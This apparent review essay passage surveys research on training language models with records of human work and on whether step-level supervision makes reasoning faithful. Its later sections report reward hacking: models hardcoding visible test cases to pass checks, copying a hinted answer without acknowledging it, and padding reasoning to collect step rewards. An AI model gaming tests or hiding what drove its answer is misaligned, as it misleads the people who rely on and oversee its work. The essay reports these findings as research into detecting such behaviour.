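A keystroke log avoids the problem of talking, since people can type as usual, but researchers have to use a theory of writing to infer the thinking from it. The most influential one comes from Linda Flower and John Hayes, who developed it in 1981 from think-aloud protocols. *IRIS* looks for the theory's three processes in keystrokes: planning (which includes setting goals), translating ideas into sentences, and reviewing.

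Writers switch between these activities rather than doing them in order. A writer looking for a word may notice that the argument is wrong, plan a new one and return to the sentence, all within a minute. The ScholaWrite students mixed their activities in much the same way.

A pause in a keystroke log is hard to interpret. Suppose a log shows "The results", then a nine-second pause, then "suggest". The writer may have been planning the paragraph, choosing between "suggest" and "prove", rereading the previous page or answering a question from a colleague. Lo Sardo and colleagues note that researchers often combine keystroke logs with other measures, such as eye tracking. Eye tracking could show that the writer was looking back at earlier text, but not what she was thinking about it.

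Asking the writer afterwards doesn't settle how they thought either. When the writers in *IRIS* disagreed with the process the software inferred from their keystrokes, the software or their memories may have been wrong.

Deletions are more informative than pauses. If a writer types "prove", deletes it and types "suggest", she has certainly rejected a word, but the log doesn't show why. She may have been cautious, a co-author may have complained, or "prove" may have appeared in the line above. A model could still learn from many such logs that researchers tend to weaken this kind of claim, without learning when they should.

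Lo Sardo and colleagues looked for planning in larger changes by comparing successive versions of essays by 61 workshop participants. They found that whole sentences were the best unit for separating one editing event from the next. Their measures distinguish periods when a writer develops existing ideas from detours that they interpret as a return to planning. Switches between the two became rarer as the essays neared completion. This is good evidence of how the texts changed but weaker evidence of planning, because a writer who considers a new structure and rejects it without typing leaves no trace.

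### Actions, reportable thoughts and later stories

The player in the invented game could also have left a log of button presses and explained the solution a week later. The log might show two minutes of inactivity, then the correct equation. The player might explain that 3 is a factor of 24, so the obvious plan was to make 8. That explanation teaches the problem well, but it leaves out the failed additions that prompted the plan.

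| Record | What it is evidence of | What imitation could teach a model |
|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes and saved versions | Actions, including rejected wording | What people do next |
| Speech during the task | Thoughts that the person attended to and could put into words | The steps that people can report, without the automatic ones between them |
| Explanation given later | What the person remembers or finds plausible | How people justify or teach a solution |

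A later explanation, such as one of Gowers's motivated proofs, may be the best training data for some purposes, but it is not a recording of how the person thought.

Recording speech and actions together lets each partly check the other. In a 1963 card-sorting study that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated a rule and then placed a card, and the placement contradicted the rule on only 11 of 34,408 trials. A writer who says "this paragraph should come first" and then moves it gives similar evidence. The move shows that the thought guided an action, and the remark shows why the writer made the move, which the keystrokes alone could not show.

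## Whether training on real records beats training on finished work

A record that shows only part of a person's thinking could still be good training data. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on records of people at work and another on the same amount of text from the finished results of that work. Ross and colleagues have come closest to this test, using traces from beginners on Pencil Code.

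### The Pencil Code experiment

Their dataset covers nine years and more than a million students. They continued the pre-training of GPT-2, an old and very small model with 124 million parameters, on five versions of the data:

| Model | Training data |
|---|---|
| Trace | Every version of each program that a student ran, in order |
| Last | Only the final version of each program |
| Synthetic | An invented history for each final version, in which the program grows by small additions |
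| Trace, reduced | A sample of the real traces, with as many distinct tokens as the final versions |
| Synthetic, reduced | A sample of the invented histories, also with as many distinct tokens as the final versions |

A trace contains much more text than its last program, so without the reduced versions, an advantage for traces might come only from the extra text.

The models also learned a list of 768 numbers for each student, which could store anything that helped predict that student's programs. In the main test, a model got a student's identity and the title of an assignment, such as "snowman", and wrote programs. Ross and colleagues then compared its final programs with the one the student had written, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how many runs of one to four tokens two texts share.

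They repeated the comparison with OLMo-2, a model with 1 billion parameters:

| Test | Final programs only | Real traces, reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar student, familiar assignment | 0.262 | 0.284 |
| New student, familiar assignment | 0.246 | 0.276 |
| Familiar student, new assignment | 0.042 | 0.059 |

In the first row, the model had seen the student and the assignment before, but never together. The model trained on real traces did better in all three tests. The differences are small, and the one in the first row could easily be chance, since each score there has a margin of error of 0.013. In the same test with GPT-2, the model trained on traces and the model trained on final programs wrote programs about equally close to the students'. Ross and colleagues suggest that the advantage of traces grows with model size, but two sizes are little evidence for a trend.

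BLEU measures how closely a program matches what a student wrote, not how good the program is. Suppose a student gives up on the snowman and leaves `dot babyblue, 100` as the final program, which produces only an error. A model would get a perfect score for reproducing this line and a low score for drawing a proper snowman. So when the paper describes models trained on traces as better at generating final programs, "better" means closer to what the students wrote.

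### Predicting what people do

Traces helped more clearly with modelling individual students. Ross and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to predict facts about each of 2,000 students from that student's 768 numbers. The facts included how often the student backtracked, how long they spent and how many comments they wrote. The numbers from the trace model gave better predictions than those from the model trained on final programs for every fact except the year the student was active.

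Some of this is unsurprising, because a final program contains no information about backtracking. But the trace model's numbers also better predicted features visible in final programs, such as how often a student used the command `await`. A student's program history therefore seems to help a model learn the student's style as well as their working habits.

Ross and colleagues also tested whether the models could repair mistakes. They took programs by new students that failed to run and had each model continue the trace. The model trained on real traces reached a program that ran in 60% to 64% of cases, compared with 39% to 45% for the synthetic model. That comparison is unfair, since the synthetic model had learned only to add lines and couldn't replace `babyblue` with `lightblue`. The team therefore trained another model on invented histories with random additions and deletions, but it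 reached a running program in only 40% to 41% of cases. They think the random edits failed because every line was equally likely to be changed, whereas students get some parts of a program wrong much more often than others.

This is the best evidence that real edits contain something useful that artificial ones lack. It still falls well short of showing better programming, because a program can run without doing what the student wanted. The team also replaced the student's identity with that of a practised student who rarely backtracked. More of the resulting programs ran, but they looked less like what the original student went on to write.

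*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) studied more experienced programmers. A code editor extension saved the current file whenever a developer paused for a second after accepting code from an AI assistant. The dataset has 53,614 pairs of before-and-after versions from 1,141 developers. A model had to predict the final version from the assistant's code and the developer's first edit.

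Fine-tuning on these records made the predictions of six small models more like what developers had written. To test whether the predictions were also right, the team wrote 15 problems with clearer answers. The best fine-tuned model scored 0.53 out of 1, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, given only three examples in its prompt, scored 0.71.

The small fine-tuned models did have one advantage, which was that they changed an average of 1.5 lines unnecessarily, compared with 3.5 for the large models. Large models often undid the developer's edit. In one problem, a developer started to add a comment inside a loop, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote the loop instead. Records of editing may therefore teach a model to leave people's work alone. But the team compared the fine-tuned models with the same models before fine-tuning, so the gains might partly come from practice at the task. The study doesn't show that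 finished code would have taught them less.

Process records are already used commercially to predict a programmer's next edit. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a Microsoft model that receives the programmer's recent edits along with the current file. In one example, the programmer has typed `class Fa` in a program about feeding fish to penguins. The earlier system extends this to `FastingPenguin`, while the new model corrects it to `Fish`. The developers produced some of the training data by replaying edit histories. Their trials compare each new version of the system with its predecessor, so they don't measure how much the histories themselves helped.

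### More varied programs

Variety is useful when a model can make several attempts at a problem, because only one has to succeed. Ross and colleagues measured variety by how little a model's programs for the same student and assignment resembled each other. With familiar students and assignments, GPT-2 wrote more varied final programs after training on real traces than after training on final programs or synthetic traces. This was also true of the reduced versions, so the extra text doesn't explain the difference.

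But variety doesn't require records of real people. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2024), in *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis*, increased it with LintSeq, a method that invents an editing history for a finished program. It uses a linter, a tool that checks code for errors without running it. Take this program (an invented example):

```
price = 20
tax = 3
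total = price + tax
print(total)
print("Thanks")
```

LintSeq deletes a line at random, say `tax = 3`. The linter then reports that the next line uses an undefined name, so LintSeq deletes that line too, and then `print(total)` for the same reason. Next it might delete `print("Thanks")`, and finally `price = 20`. Reversing these deletions gives a history that adds the price, then the thank-you message, and then the three lines about tax and the total together. Each stage passes the linter, though hardly anyone would write the program in that order.

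Piterbarg and colleagues used about 89,000 programs, each with an instruction saying what it should do. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on the complete programs and another on five invented histories per program, with the same number of training steps. For the four larger models, which had 2.6 to 14 billion parameters, training on the histories raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt by an average of 2.3 percentage points on HumanEval and 4.3 on MBPP, another set of short programming problems. The gains on two harder benchmarks were 3.1 and 1.1 points. The advantage grew as the models made more attempts, even when the comparison allowed for the extra computation.

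The divisions between edits have to make sense. When the team removed the linter and split programs at random, their smallest model's HumanEval score fell from 6.4% to 4.5%. So a model can benefit from training on a program in coherent pieces even if nobody wrote it that way. Some of the extra variety may come from seeing the same program in five different orders, which training on complete programs doesn't provide.

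LintSeq histories contain no deletions, so they have no false starts, like the reconstructed repositories that Zeng and colleagues produced. The benefits of training on them can't come from examples of someone making a mistake and correcting it.

### Mistakes followed by corrections

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, directly tested whether training on mistakes helps a model. They noted that writers usually delete the errors they spot, so models rarely see an error followed immediately by its correction. Such text wouldn't obviously help, since a model trained on mistakes might learn to make them, and training on correct solutions seems a more sensible way to get correct solutions.

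They used artificial word problems so that a program could insert mistakes and add corrections that were certain to be right. In a much simpler example than theirs, a school has 3 floors, and each floor has 2 more classrooms than the school has floors. How many classrooms are there? A correct solution works out the classrooms per floor, 5, and then the total, 15. The typical mistake is to start on the total before working out the classrooms per floor. The altered training text starts to define the total, then has a marker indicating a step back, and then continues with the classrooms per floor.

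The team trained models from scratch on the same number of tokens. Because mistakes make solutions longer, the models trained on more mistakes got fewer problems. Training problems needed up to 15 operations, while the hardest test problems in this set needed 23. The team also tried fake mistakes, which it made by copying the start of a later step to an earlier point in the solution. Some of these aren't errors, but a program can add them without analyzing the problem.

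| Chance of inserting a mistake at each step | Accuracy with real errors | Accuracy with fake mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 90.1% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 91.0% |
| 50% | 93.6% | 61.1% |

Training on mistakes and corrections clearly helped. Choosing among several candidate solutions, or going back and trying again when a detector noticed an error, helped less, raising accuracy by only a couple of points.

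The models also rarely made the mistakes they had trained on. When mistakes were inserted at 20% of steps, they stepped back less than 0.3 times per problem on average. Suppose a step has two correct options and eight wrong ones, and half the training examples start with a wrong one. Each correct option then has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that picks the most likely option will still be right.

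Human mistakes are probably less evenly spread. If most beginners first try `babyblue`, a model trained on their traces could assign the wrong colour a higher probability than any correct one. People also notice some mistakes an hour later or not at all, whereas Ye and colleagues followed every mistake with an immediate correction.

It also mattered when the model trained on mistakes. The team took a model that had trained only on correct solutions and fine-tuned it on mistakes and corrections with LoRA, a method that saves compute by adjusting only a small number of added parameters. Accuracy did not improve significantly, and in some cases it fell. Updating the whole model worked, but needed about as much data as the original training. If human records behave similarly, light fine-tuning on a small dataset may understate what they could contribute to pre-training.

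These experiments suggest that a model can learn something from errors and corrections that it doesn't learn from correct solutions alone. They also weaken the case for recording people, because a simple program that inserts fake mistakes could provide nearly all the benefit if it didn't insert too many. But the problems were artificial, and the authors don't claim that their data would directly improve a commercial model.

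### Changes to real software

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested records of human work on a more realistic task in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*. They collected 16.4 million pull requests from GitHub, each a set of proposed changes to a software project with a description for reviewers. After continuing the pre-training of a 32-billion-parameter model on about 2 million of them, they fine-tuned it to find and fix bugs and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects.

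| Continued pre-training | Problems solved | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | None |
| Pull requests prepared by an older method | 20.4% | 17.4 billion |
| Selected pull requests, Python only | 27.8% | 3.8 billion |
| Selected pull requests, 12 languages | 30.6% | 17.7 billion |

How the records were prepared made a large difference. The older method described changes by line number and kept many changes to configuration files. Zhu and colleagues instead showed the exact passage to find and its replacement, and added the original bug report. On the Python data, using line numbers lowered the score from 27.8% to 24.4%, and omitting the bug reports lowered it to 25.7%. Training with the older method also lowered the model's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, from 54.1% to 47.6%, while the new method raised it to 59.8%.

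This is strong evidence that records of human changes can improve task accuracy. But none of the comparison models trained on the same amount of finished code, so some of the gain may come from extra training on software. The training format also closely matched the test, which required the same kind of replacement.

The selected pull requests also show little of how programmers work. The team discarded proposals that the project hadn't accepted and those by automated accounts, keeping fewer than one in five. Each remaining example shows only the code before and after an accepted change, so any failed attempts in between are missing, as they are from commits. *Diff Diffusion* (2026) describes another code-editing model that starts with large numbers of saved changes from open-source projects, which have the same limitation.

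### Human-written and model-written reasoning

In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) compared long solutions to math problems written by people with those written by a reasoning model. They asked former competition contestants, now students, professors and engineers, to solve 50 problems and document their thinking in great detail. They had QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, solve the same problems. They then fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-32B on each set of solutions and tested them on 256 competition problems.

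The first human solutions worked badly, so the team revised them three times:

1. They divided each solution into labelled stages, including false starts introduced by "But wait...".
2. They added a stage in which the solver tries simple cases.
3. They put the steps in the order in which someone might discover them. For example, a solver might find that angles A and B are equal, then that B and C are equal, and only then conclude that the triangle is equilateral. The earlier versions often stated the conclusion first.

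| Training examples | Correct on one attempt | Correct by majority of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None, but examples of reasoning in the prompt | 5.4% | 13.3% |
| 50 human solutions, first version | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| 50 human solutions, final version | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Final version, edited by a language model | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| 4,953 solutions by an ordinary model | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| 50 solutions by QwQ | 19.3% | 33.6% |

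Training on the human solutions was no better than putting a few examples of QwQ's reasoning in the prompt, and the revisions didn't help. The QwQ solutions worked far better, although they were only slightly longer. They still worked when the team removed phrases such as "but wait" or chose solutions with wrong answers. Adding these phrases to other solutions is therefore unlikely to be enough.

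Du and colleagues suspect that the human solutions failed partly because several people wrote them, and a mix of styles is hard to learn from 50 examples. The improvement after a language model edited them fits this explanation, but the team didn't test solutions by a single author. QwQ's way of writing may also have been easier for the model in training to learn because both models came from the same developer.

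The result is a reason not to assume that people's explanations are good training data. It is much weaker evidence against training on process records, because nobody recorded the volunteers while they were still stuck. Du and colleagues acknowledge that people usually write up a solution after solving the problem informally, and the final version of the volunteers' text only rearranged the steps into a plausible order of discovery.

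Sorting the training experiments by what improved shows where the evidence is missing:

| What improved | Study | Source of the process | Control trained on finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling people | Ross and colleagues | Students' real traces | Yes |
| Modelling people | Liang and colleagues | Developers' real edits | No |
| Diversity | Ross and colleagues | Students' real traces | Yes |
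| Diversity and task accuracy | Piterbarg and colleagues | Invented edits | Yes |
| Task accuracy | Ye and colleagues | Inserted mistakes | Yes |
| Task accuracy | Zhu and colleagues | Accepted changes by programmers | No |
| None of these | Du and colleagues | Solutions written up by people | No |

None of these studies compares how many problems a model solves when trained on real human records with how many it solves when trained on an equal amount of finished work. Ross and colleagues had suitable data and controls, but they mostly measured how closely their models resembled students. Piterbarg and colleagues and Ye and colleagues measured accuracy, but they didn't use records of people.

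### Records in the prompt

Other researchers have given models records of people at work without training the models on them. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) used 630 spoken remarks by ten students solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the student's next remark.

The model sounded too much like an expert. After one student said only "Two atoms", it set out the problem step by step and explained most of the solution. Its remarks were much longer than the students' and followed more closely from what had come before. Giving it the problem and the tutor's feedback made its remarks only slightly more like the students', and even more coherent.

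GPT-4.1 also overestimated how often students would get the next step right. The probability it stated averaged 69% when it saw only the previous remark and 83% when it saw the full context, but students were right about 36% of the time. This is poor calibration about other people's answers, which may differ from a model's calibration about its own.

Borchers and colleagues attribute these faults partly to training on polished expert solutions. That is plausible, but the faults could also come from training models to give clear and helpful answers, or from prompts that didn't describe how novices talk. The team recommends fine-tuning on real think-aloud protocols but hasn't tried it. Doing so would help separate these explanations.

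Two studies from 2025 gave Google's Gemini keystroke logs and saved drafts so that it could comment on students' essays. In the earlier study, *I Wrote, I Paused, I Rewrote* (Zafar, Minhas and colleagues, 2025), 13 of the 18 students who answered a survey felt the feedback reflected why they had made revisions. Ten were uneasy that it mentioned mistakes they had already corrected. The students saw no feedback based on the essay alone, so they couldn't judge whether the logs had improved the feedback.

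Zafar, Yousaf and Minhas (2025), in *Can You See Me Think?*, added that comparison for 52 essays. Of the 52 sets of comments on the essay's quality, 12 mentioned revision when Gemini had the logs and none did when it didn't, as one would expect. Of four scores, only the one for organisation changed significantly, by half a point out of five. The text describes this as an increase, but the table defines the difference in the opposite direction. Even if the score did rise, no teacher marked the essays for comparison, so the logs may have made Gemini's marking more generous rather than more accurate.

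## Whether supervising reasoning steps makes reasoning more faithful

Few researchers have trained models on records of people at work, but many have trained them with feedback on steps that the models wrote themselves. Several report that this process supervision makes reasoning more faithful, but they use "faithful" for different properties, and reasoning can have some of these without the others.

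### Correct, supported and causal steps

Suppose a model reads this notice: "The museum opens at 10 on Saturdays and at 12 on Sundays. The concert is on Sunday." The question is when the museum opens on the day of the concert, and the prompt includes a professor's guess of 12. The model writes two steps, "The concert is on Sunday" and "The museum opens at 12 on Sundays", and answers 12, but it actually copied that answer from the professor's guess.

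| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The steps are correct | Compare each step with the facts | Pass |
| The documents support the steps | Look for each step in the notice | Pass |
| The steps affect the answer | Change the second step to "10" and see whether the answer changes | Fail, because the answer is still 12 |

If the professor had guessed 10, the model would have answered 10. Nobody could discover this by checking the steps, however carefully.

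A step can also be supported by the notice and still be wrong, if the notice is out of date. A wrong step can still determine the answer, as when a pupil makes a mistake in the second line of a sum and carries it through to the end.

Faithfulness concerns what determined the answer, and only the third property addresses that. In Jia and colleagues' terms, even that test shows only that a step is necessary, not that the reasoning is complete.

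### Feedback on correctness

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues studied whether models' reasoning steps were correct on school mathematics problems. Among solutions with the right answer, they reduced the share containing a reasoning mistake from 14.0% in the best earlier results to 3.4%. Training on final answers alone led to about as many wrong answers as process-based feedback and needed fewer labels. To get correct steps, however, the team needed either process-based feedback or a reward model that had learned to emulate it.

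The 14.0% figure comes from earlier work and the 3.4% figure is the team's best result, so the fall doesn't isolate the effect of feedback on steps. Their process-based methods also included imitating finished human solutions.

In a cleaner comparison, Lightman and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on identical sets of solutions and varied only the labels. Some models learned from a label on every step, some from a single label on the whole solution, and some from whether the final answer was right. A larger reward model supplied the first two kinds of label. Labeling every step worked best, whether the team used one solution per problem or 200.

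Labeling each reasoning step works better than labeling only the final answer, partly because a final answer can be right by luck. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) explains that a reward model trained on final answers is rewarded for approving lucky solutions, and puts the advantage of step labels at about 8%.

*FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of flawed solutions for research on oversight, suggests that this success could guide models to more faithful reasoning. The evidence doesn't show this, because the reward models learned to recognise good solutions, and the comparison didn't test whether the steps in those solutions had determined the answers. *FindTheFlaws* also leaves open whether training on mathematical steps would help to find errors in medicine or law, where mistakes are less clear-cut.

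Correct answers with faulty reasoning are still common. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,000 solutions by the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using Claude as the judge. Claude flagged flawed reasoning in 26% of the solutions with correct answers.

In one of their examples, four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and has a different weight. The task is to find it in as few weighings as possible on a balance. The model first weighs the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. This is a poor test because the two sides wouldn't balance even if all the coins were genuine. A useful first weighing would put the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3-gram coin. The model still correctly concludes that two weighings are enough, so a reward for the final answer would reinforce the whole solution.

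The team express the problem as a formula. If α is the probability that the reasoning is valid, and ε is the chance that invalid reasoning reaches the right answer anyway, the expected reward is about

α + ε(1 − α).

The second term is the reward for luck. With α = 0.6 and ε = 0.2, it contributes 0.08 of a total of 0.68.

Their remedy uses step scores to choose which solutions to train on, but not as rewards, because a model can learn to exploit a reward. When the team discarded the half of the correct solutions with the lowest scores, they removed 66% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50%, so the filter helps but leaves about a third of the flawed solutions in. They report that training with the filter improved accuracy and the quality of intermediate reasoning.

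### Feedback on support from documents

In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) studied tasks in which a model has to reason from documents. They call a step "context-faithful" if the documents state it or logically imply it. If a museum's notice doesn't mention parking, a step that says parking is free is not context-faithful, even if it is true. They say this property is different from whether the reasoning reflects the model's internal process.

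People labelled 2,044 steps in 437 pieces of reasoning. Of the pieces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. The team chose cases where its automatic judges disagreed, so the figure applies to difficult cases rather than typical ones.

The training experiment used three sizes of the open model Qwen3. One version of each was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for its final answers. Another also received a reward for each step that the documents supported, from a process reward model that the team had trained for the purpose. Two judge models, one Qwen and one Gemma, then scored how well the documents supported the steps.

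| Model size (parameters) | Judge | Before training | Answer reward only | Answer and step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Qwen | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| 1.7 billion | Gemma | 68.2 | 64.8 | 74.1 |
| 4 billion | Qwen | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| 4 billion | Gemma | 74.3 | 75.6 | 76.2 |
| 8 billion | Qwen | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |
| 8 billion | Gemma | 78.4 | 77.5 | 79.8 |

With the answer reward alone, the smallest model got better at the tasks, but its steps became less supported. Adding the step reward more than reversed the loss of support and improved the answers a little further. The effect was much smaller in the larger models. At 4 billion parameters, the answer reward did not reduce support, and the step reward added only about one point.

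The judges are not fully independent of the training, because the Qwen judge and a model from the Gemma family helped label the data for the process reward model. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning what these judges accept.

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, used separate checkers for training and testing. They worked with small reasoning models that answer questions about a passage, and called their method FaithRL. It has four parts:

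1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. A checker called HHEM-2.1 compares each sentence of the reasoning with the passage.
3. If the answer is right, each supported sentence earns 1 and each unsupported one earns −1. If the answer is wrong, all the reasoning gets −1.
4. When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the software cuts the reasoning off just before it and has the model continue again from there. Training then compares the two continuations.

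Models learned to get the step reward by writing sentences that were true but added nothing, so Nie and colleagues added a penalty for sentences that closely repeated earlier ones.

They used a different model, Qwen3-32B, to measure the share of unsupported sentences in reasoning about news articles:

| Model | Final answer | Before training | After FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Right | 21.0% | 7.5% |
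| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Wrong | 40.6% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Right | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Wrong | 19.7% | 11.5% |

Because Qwen3-32B hadn't supplied the rewards, these gains can't come only from exploiting a weakness of HHEM-2.1. Training the DeepSeek model on answers alone instead made its reasoning less well supported, even as its answers became better supported.

FaithRL's improvement depended on more than the step reward. Across five sets of questions, the passage supported 66.2% of the DeepSeek model's answers before training and 79.8% after. Without the fourth part of the method, in which the model retries from the point of failure, the figure was only 67.2%, so retrying was essential to the improvement in answers. The team didn't report the same comparison for the reasoning.

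Unsupported reasoning steps can matter even when the final answer is right. Nie and colleagues found such cases and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the unsupported sentences. The untrained DeepSeek model gave unsupported answers to 59% of these questions. The team kept the hardest of five candidate questions each time, so 59% overstates how often this would happen in ordinary use, but the result shows that the model repeats some of these mistakes when asked about them.

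### Feedback on medical reasoning

Doctors need more from reasoning than sentences that match a source. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) based their rewards on the five stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the decision. They developed 26 yes-or-no criteria with clinicians. Software and a medical expert then refined these to 15.

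Their model can search medical texts several times before it answers. A judge model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, scores each step only on the stages relevant to it. A search, for example, gets a score for acquiring evidence but not for assessing the final decision. Training compares the score with those of other steps taken in a similar situation and combines the result with the usual reward for the answer:

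A = A(answer) + 0.05 × A(step).

Each A is an advantage, as in R1-Zero's training.

One of their examples is a 12-year-old with leprosy and four skin patches. The guidelines the model retrieves recommend three drugs for the type with six or more patches and two for the milder type. An untrained model writes that the child has only four patches but still chooses three drugs. The trained model uses the number of patches to choose two. The team selected these two responses to show the difference, so they don't indicate how often training helps.

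Over seven medical benchmarks, a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.8% accuracy with the step rewards and 41.0% with a reward for answers alone. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 61.2% and 56.5%. Average scores on the criteria rose from 32 to 47 for the smaller model and from 35 to 51 for the larger one.

Scoring each step separately also worked better than giving the whole process one score. With a single score, the smaller model averaged only 40 on the criteria. Zhang and colleagues explain that a good early search may get a low reward because of a poor appraisal several steps later.

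These scores measure good medical practice, including asking a precise question and supporting answers with evidence. They don't show whether the model's answer depended on the evidence it cited. The comparison also doesn't score a model trained on answers alone on the same criteria, so some of the improvement might have happened without feedback on steps.

### Removing a step

To test whether a step affects the answer, researchers disturb it. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, did this by removing one sentence at a time. They gave the model the question and the remaining sentences, and checked whether its answer changed. They call the share of removals that change the answer "necessity". They also gave the model each sentence alone, and call the share of sentences that are enough to recover the answer "sufficiency". Their overall score is

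necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

For example, suppose a chain has six sentences. Removing either of two sentences changes the answer, and one sentence is enough by itself to produce the answer, so the other five are not. The score is 2/6 × 5/6, or about 0.28.

Researchers tested 16 models. On school mathematics problems, removing a sentence from the model's reasoning changed the answer 88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini, 9% for GPT-5.4 and 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. They conclude that most leading models write "decorative" reasoning.

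If removing a sentence from a model's reasoning leaves its answer unchanged, the model can manage without that sentence, but it may still have used it the first time. The question remains in the prompt, so a capable model can redo a missing calculation, just as a good student can complete a worked solution with a line missing.

Repetition can have the same effect. Basu and Chakraborty argue that this can't explain their lowest scores. They reason that if a model has k complete routes to an answer, necessity can be at most 1/k. GPT-5.4's necessity was 0.1% when it judged whether reviews were positive, which they take to imply at least 1,000 routes. But that limit would imply at most 1,000 routes. With just two complete routes, removing any one step leaves the other route intact, so necessity is zero.

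They also attribute high necessity to reinforcement learning, but the evidence for this is thin because two of their three main examples are smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They cite another study in which reinforcement learning on correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

### Rewarding steps for affecting the answer

Basu and Chakraborty then used necessity as a training reward. The software drops a random step, and the model gains reward if its answer changes and loses reward if the answer stays the same. In the museum example, the model would lose reward if it still answered 12 without the step about Sunday opening.

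They tried this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 200 mathematics problems. A version of the method reached an average reward of −0.13, compared with −0.34 for training on correctness. They didn't run their removal test on the trained model, so they haven't shown that its steps became more necessary.

One figure in the paper suggests that the reasoning may not have become more faithful. To protect faithfulness during training, the method sets a minimum for a measure of how much removing a step shifts the probabilities of different answers. This measure can't be negative, so the minimum of −0.05 could never have any effect. The measure stayed at about 0.0000035 throughout, so removing a step hardly affected the answer.

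Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, provide better evidence. They replace a step with an irrelevant fact in the same style and have the model continue from there. The score for step i is

sᵢ = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾),

where q is the question, a is the original answer, r is the original reasoning and r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the reasoning after the change. A score of 3 means that the change made the original answer about 20 times less likely.

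The team then fine-tuned the model on reasoning that the replacement had disrupted. The training excluded the irrelevant fact, so that the model wouldn't learn to write such things, but included the text that followed. In many cases the team also added the correct answer at the end to preserve accuracy.

One test question was whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore at a funeral, given that happy hardcore is energetic dance music and funerals are sombre. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote four sensible steps and answered yes, but each step scored zero. After training, it gave the same answer in three steps, each scoring about 3.

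Average scores rose for all three models on all three sets of questions. On school mathematics, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.58 to 1.33, while its accuracy fell from 90% to 87%. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy overall, but Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 50% to 41% on the same problems, and the margins of error don't overlap. When the team gave the correct answers no weight in training, Qwen3-8B's score reached 3.14 and its accuracy dropped to 39%.

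One reason to expect this conflict is that the training favours models that follow a bad step rather than ignore or correct it. The team discarded examples in which the model ignored the irrelevant fact or corrected itself, because those scored too low. Someone who wants to inspect the reasoning may welcome this, since the text then actually influences the answer. But a good reasoner should sometimes notice that a step makes no sense, and training on mistakes followed by corrections has improved accuracy on artificial word problems.

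### Controlling the flow of information

Jia and colleagues tried to make models depend on their reasoning without scoring any steps. They describe two paths from a prompt P to an answer A, one through the chain of thought (P → C → A) and a shortcut that skips it (P → A). Rewarding answers with ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen both paths.

They left the rewards unchanged and altered what the model could learn from them. They tried four methods:

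- The answer can't use the prompt directly while the software calculates the update.
- The answer can use the prompt, but training doesn't strengthen that connection.
- Only the positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to changes in the network. The team call this CoT Gradient.
- The software disturbs the network's internal representation of the prompt, which makes the shortcut less reliable.

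In one experiment, a small model was trained on arithmetic problems with the hint "A Stanford professor guessed", followed by a number that was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model increasingly copied the hint but seldom mentioned it. All four methods made the hint appear in the reasoning much more often, and CoT Gradient also improved accuracy when the hint was wrong.

A model could learn to mention a hint in its chain of thought without relying on that mention to reach its answer. The team therefore changed the hint's number in either the prompt or the chain of thought and compared the effects on the answer. With ordinary training, the effect of changing the prompt grew. With the first three methods, changing the chain of thought had at least about as much effect as changing the prompt.

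In another experiment, models had to repair faulty programs and earned a reward for passing tests they could see. They soon learned to cheat by writing a table of the test cases and their expected results. Such programs pass the visible tests but fail on new inputs. After ordinary training, a model would reason about handling empty lists and then write a program that just looked up the results. With three of the four methods, the table usually appeared in the reasoning too. The second method did no better than ordinary training.

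The models still cheated whichever method the team used, passing nearly all the visible tests but only about a third of the hidden ones. The training made the cheating easier to catch but did not make it less common.

This is good evidence that training can make reasoning more faithful, but not that process supervision does, because nobody scored the steps. Jia and colleagues also didn't compare their methods with a process reward model, so it isn't clear which works better.

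### Gains on measures that training did not reward

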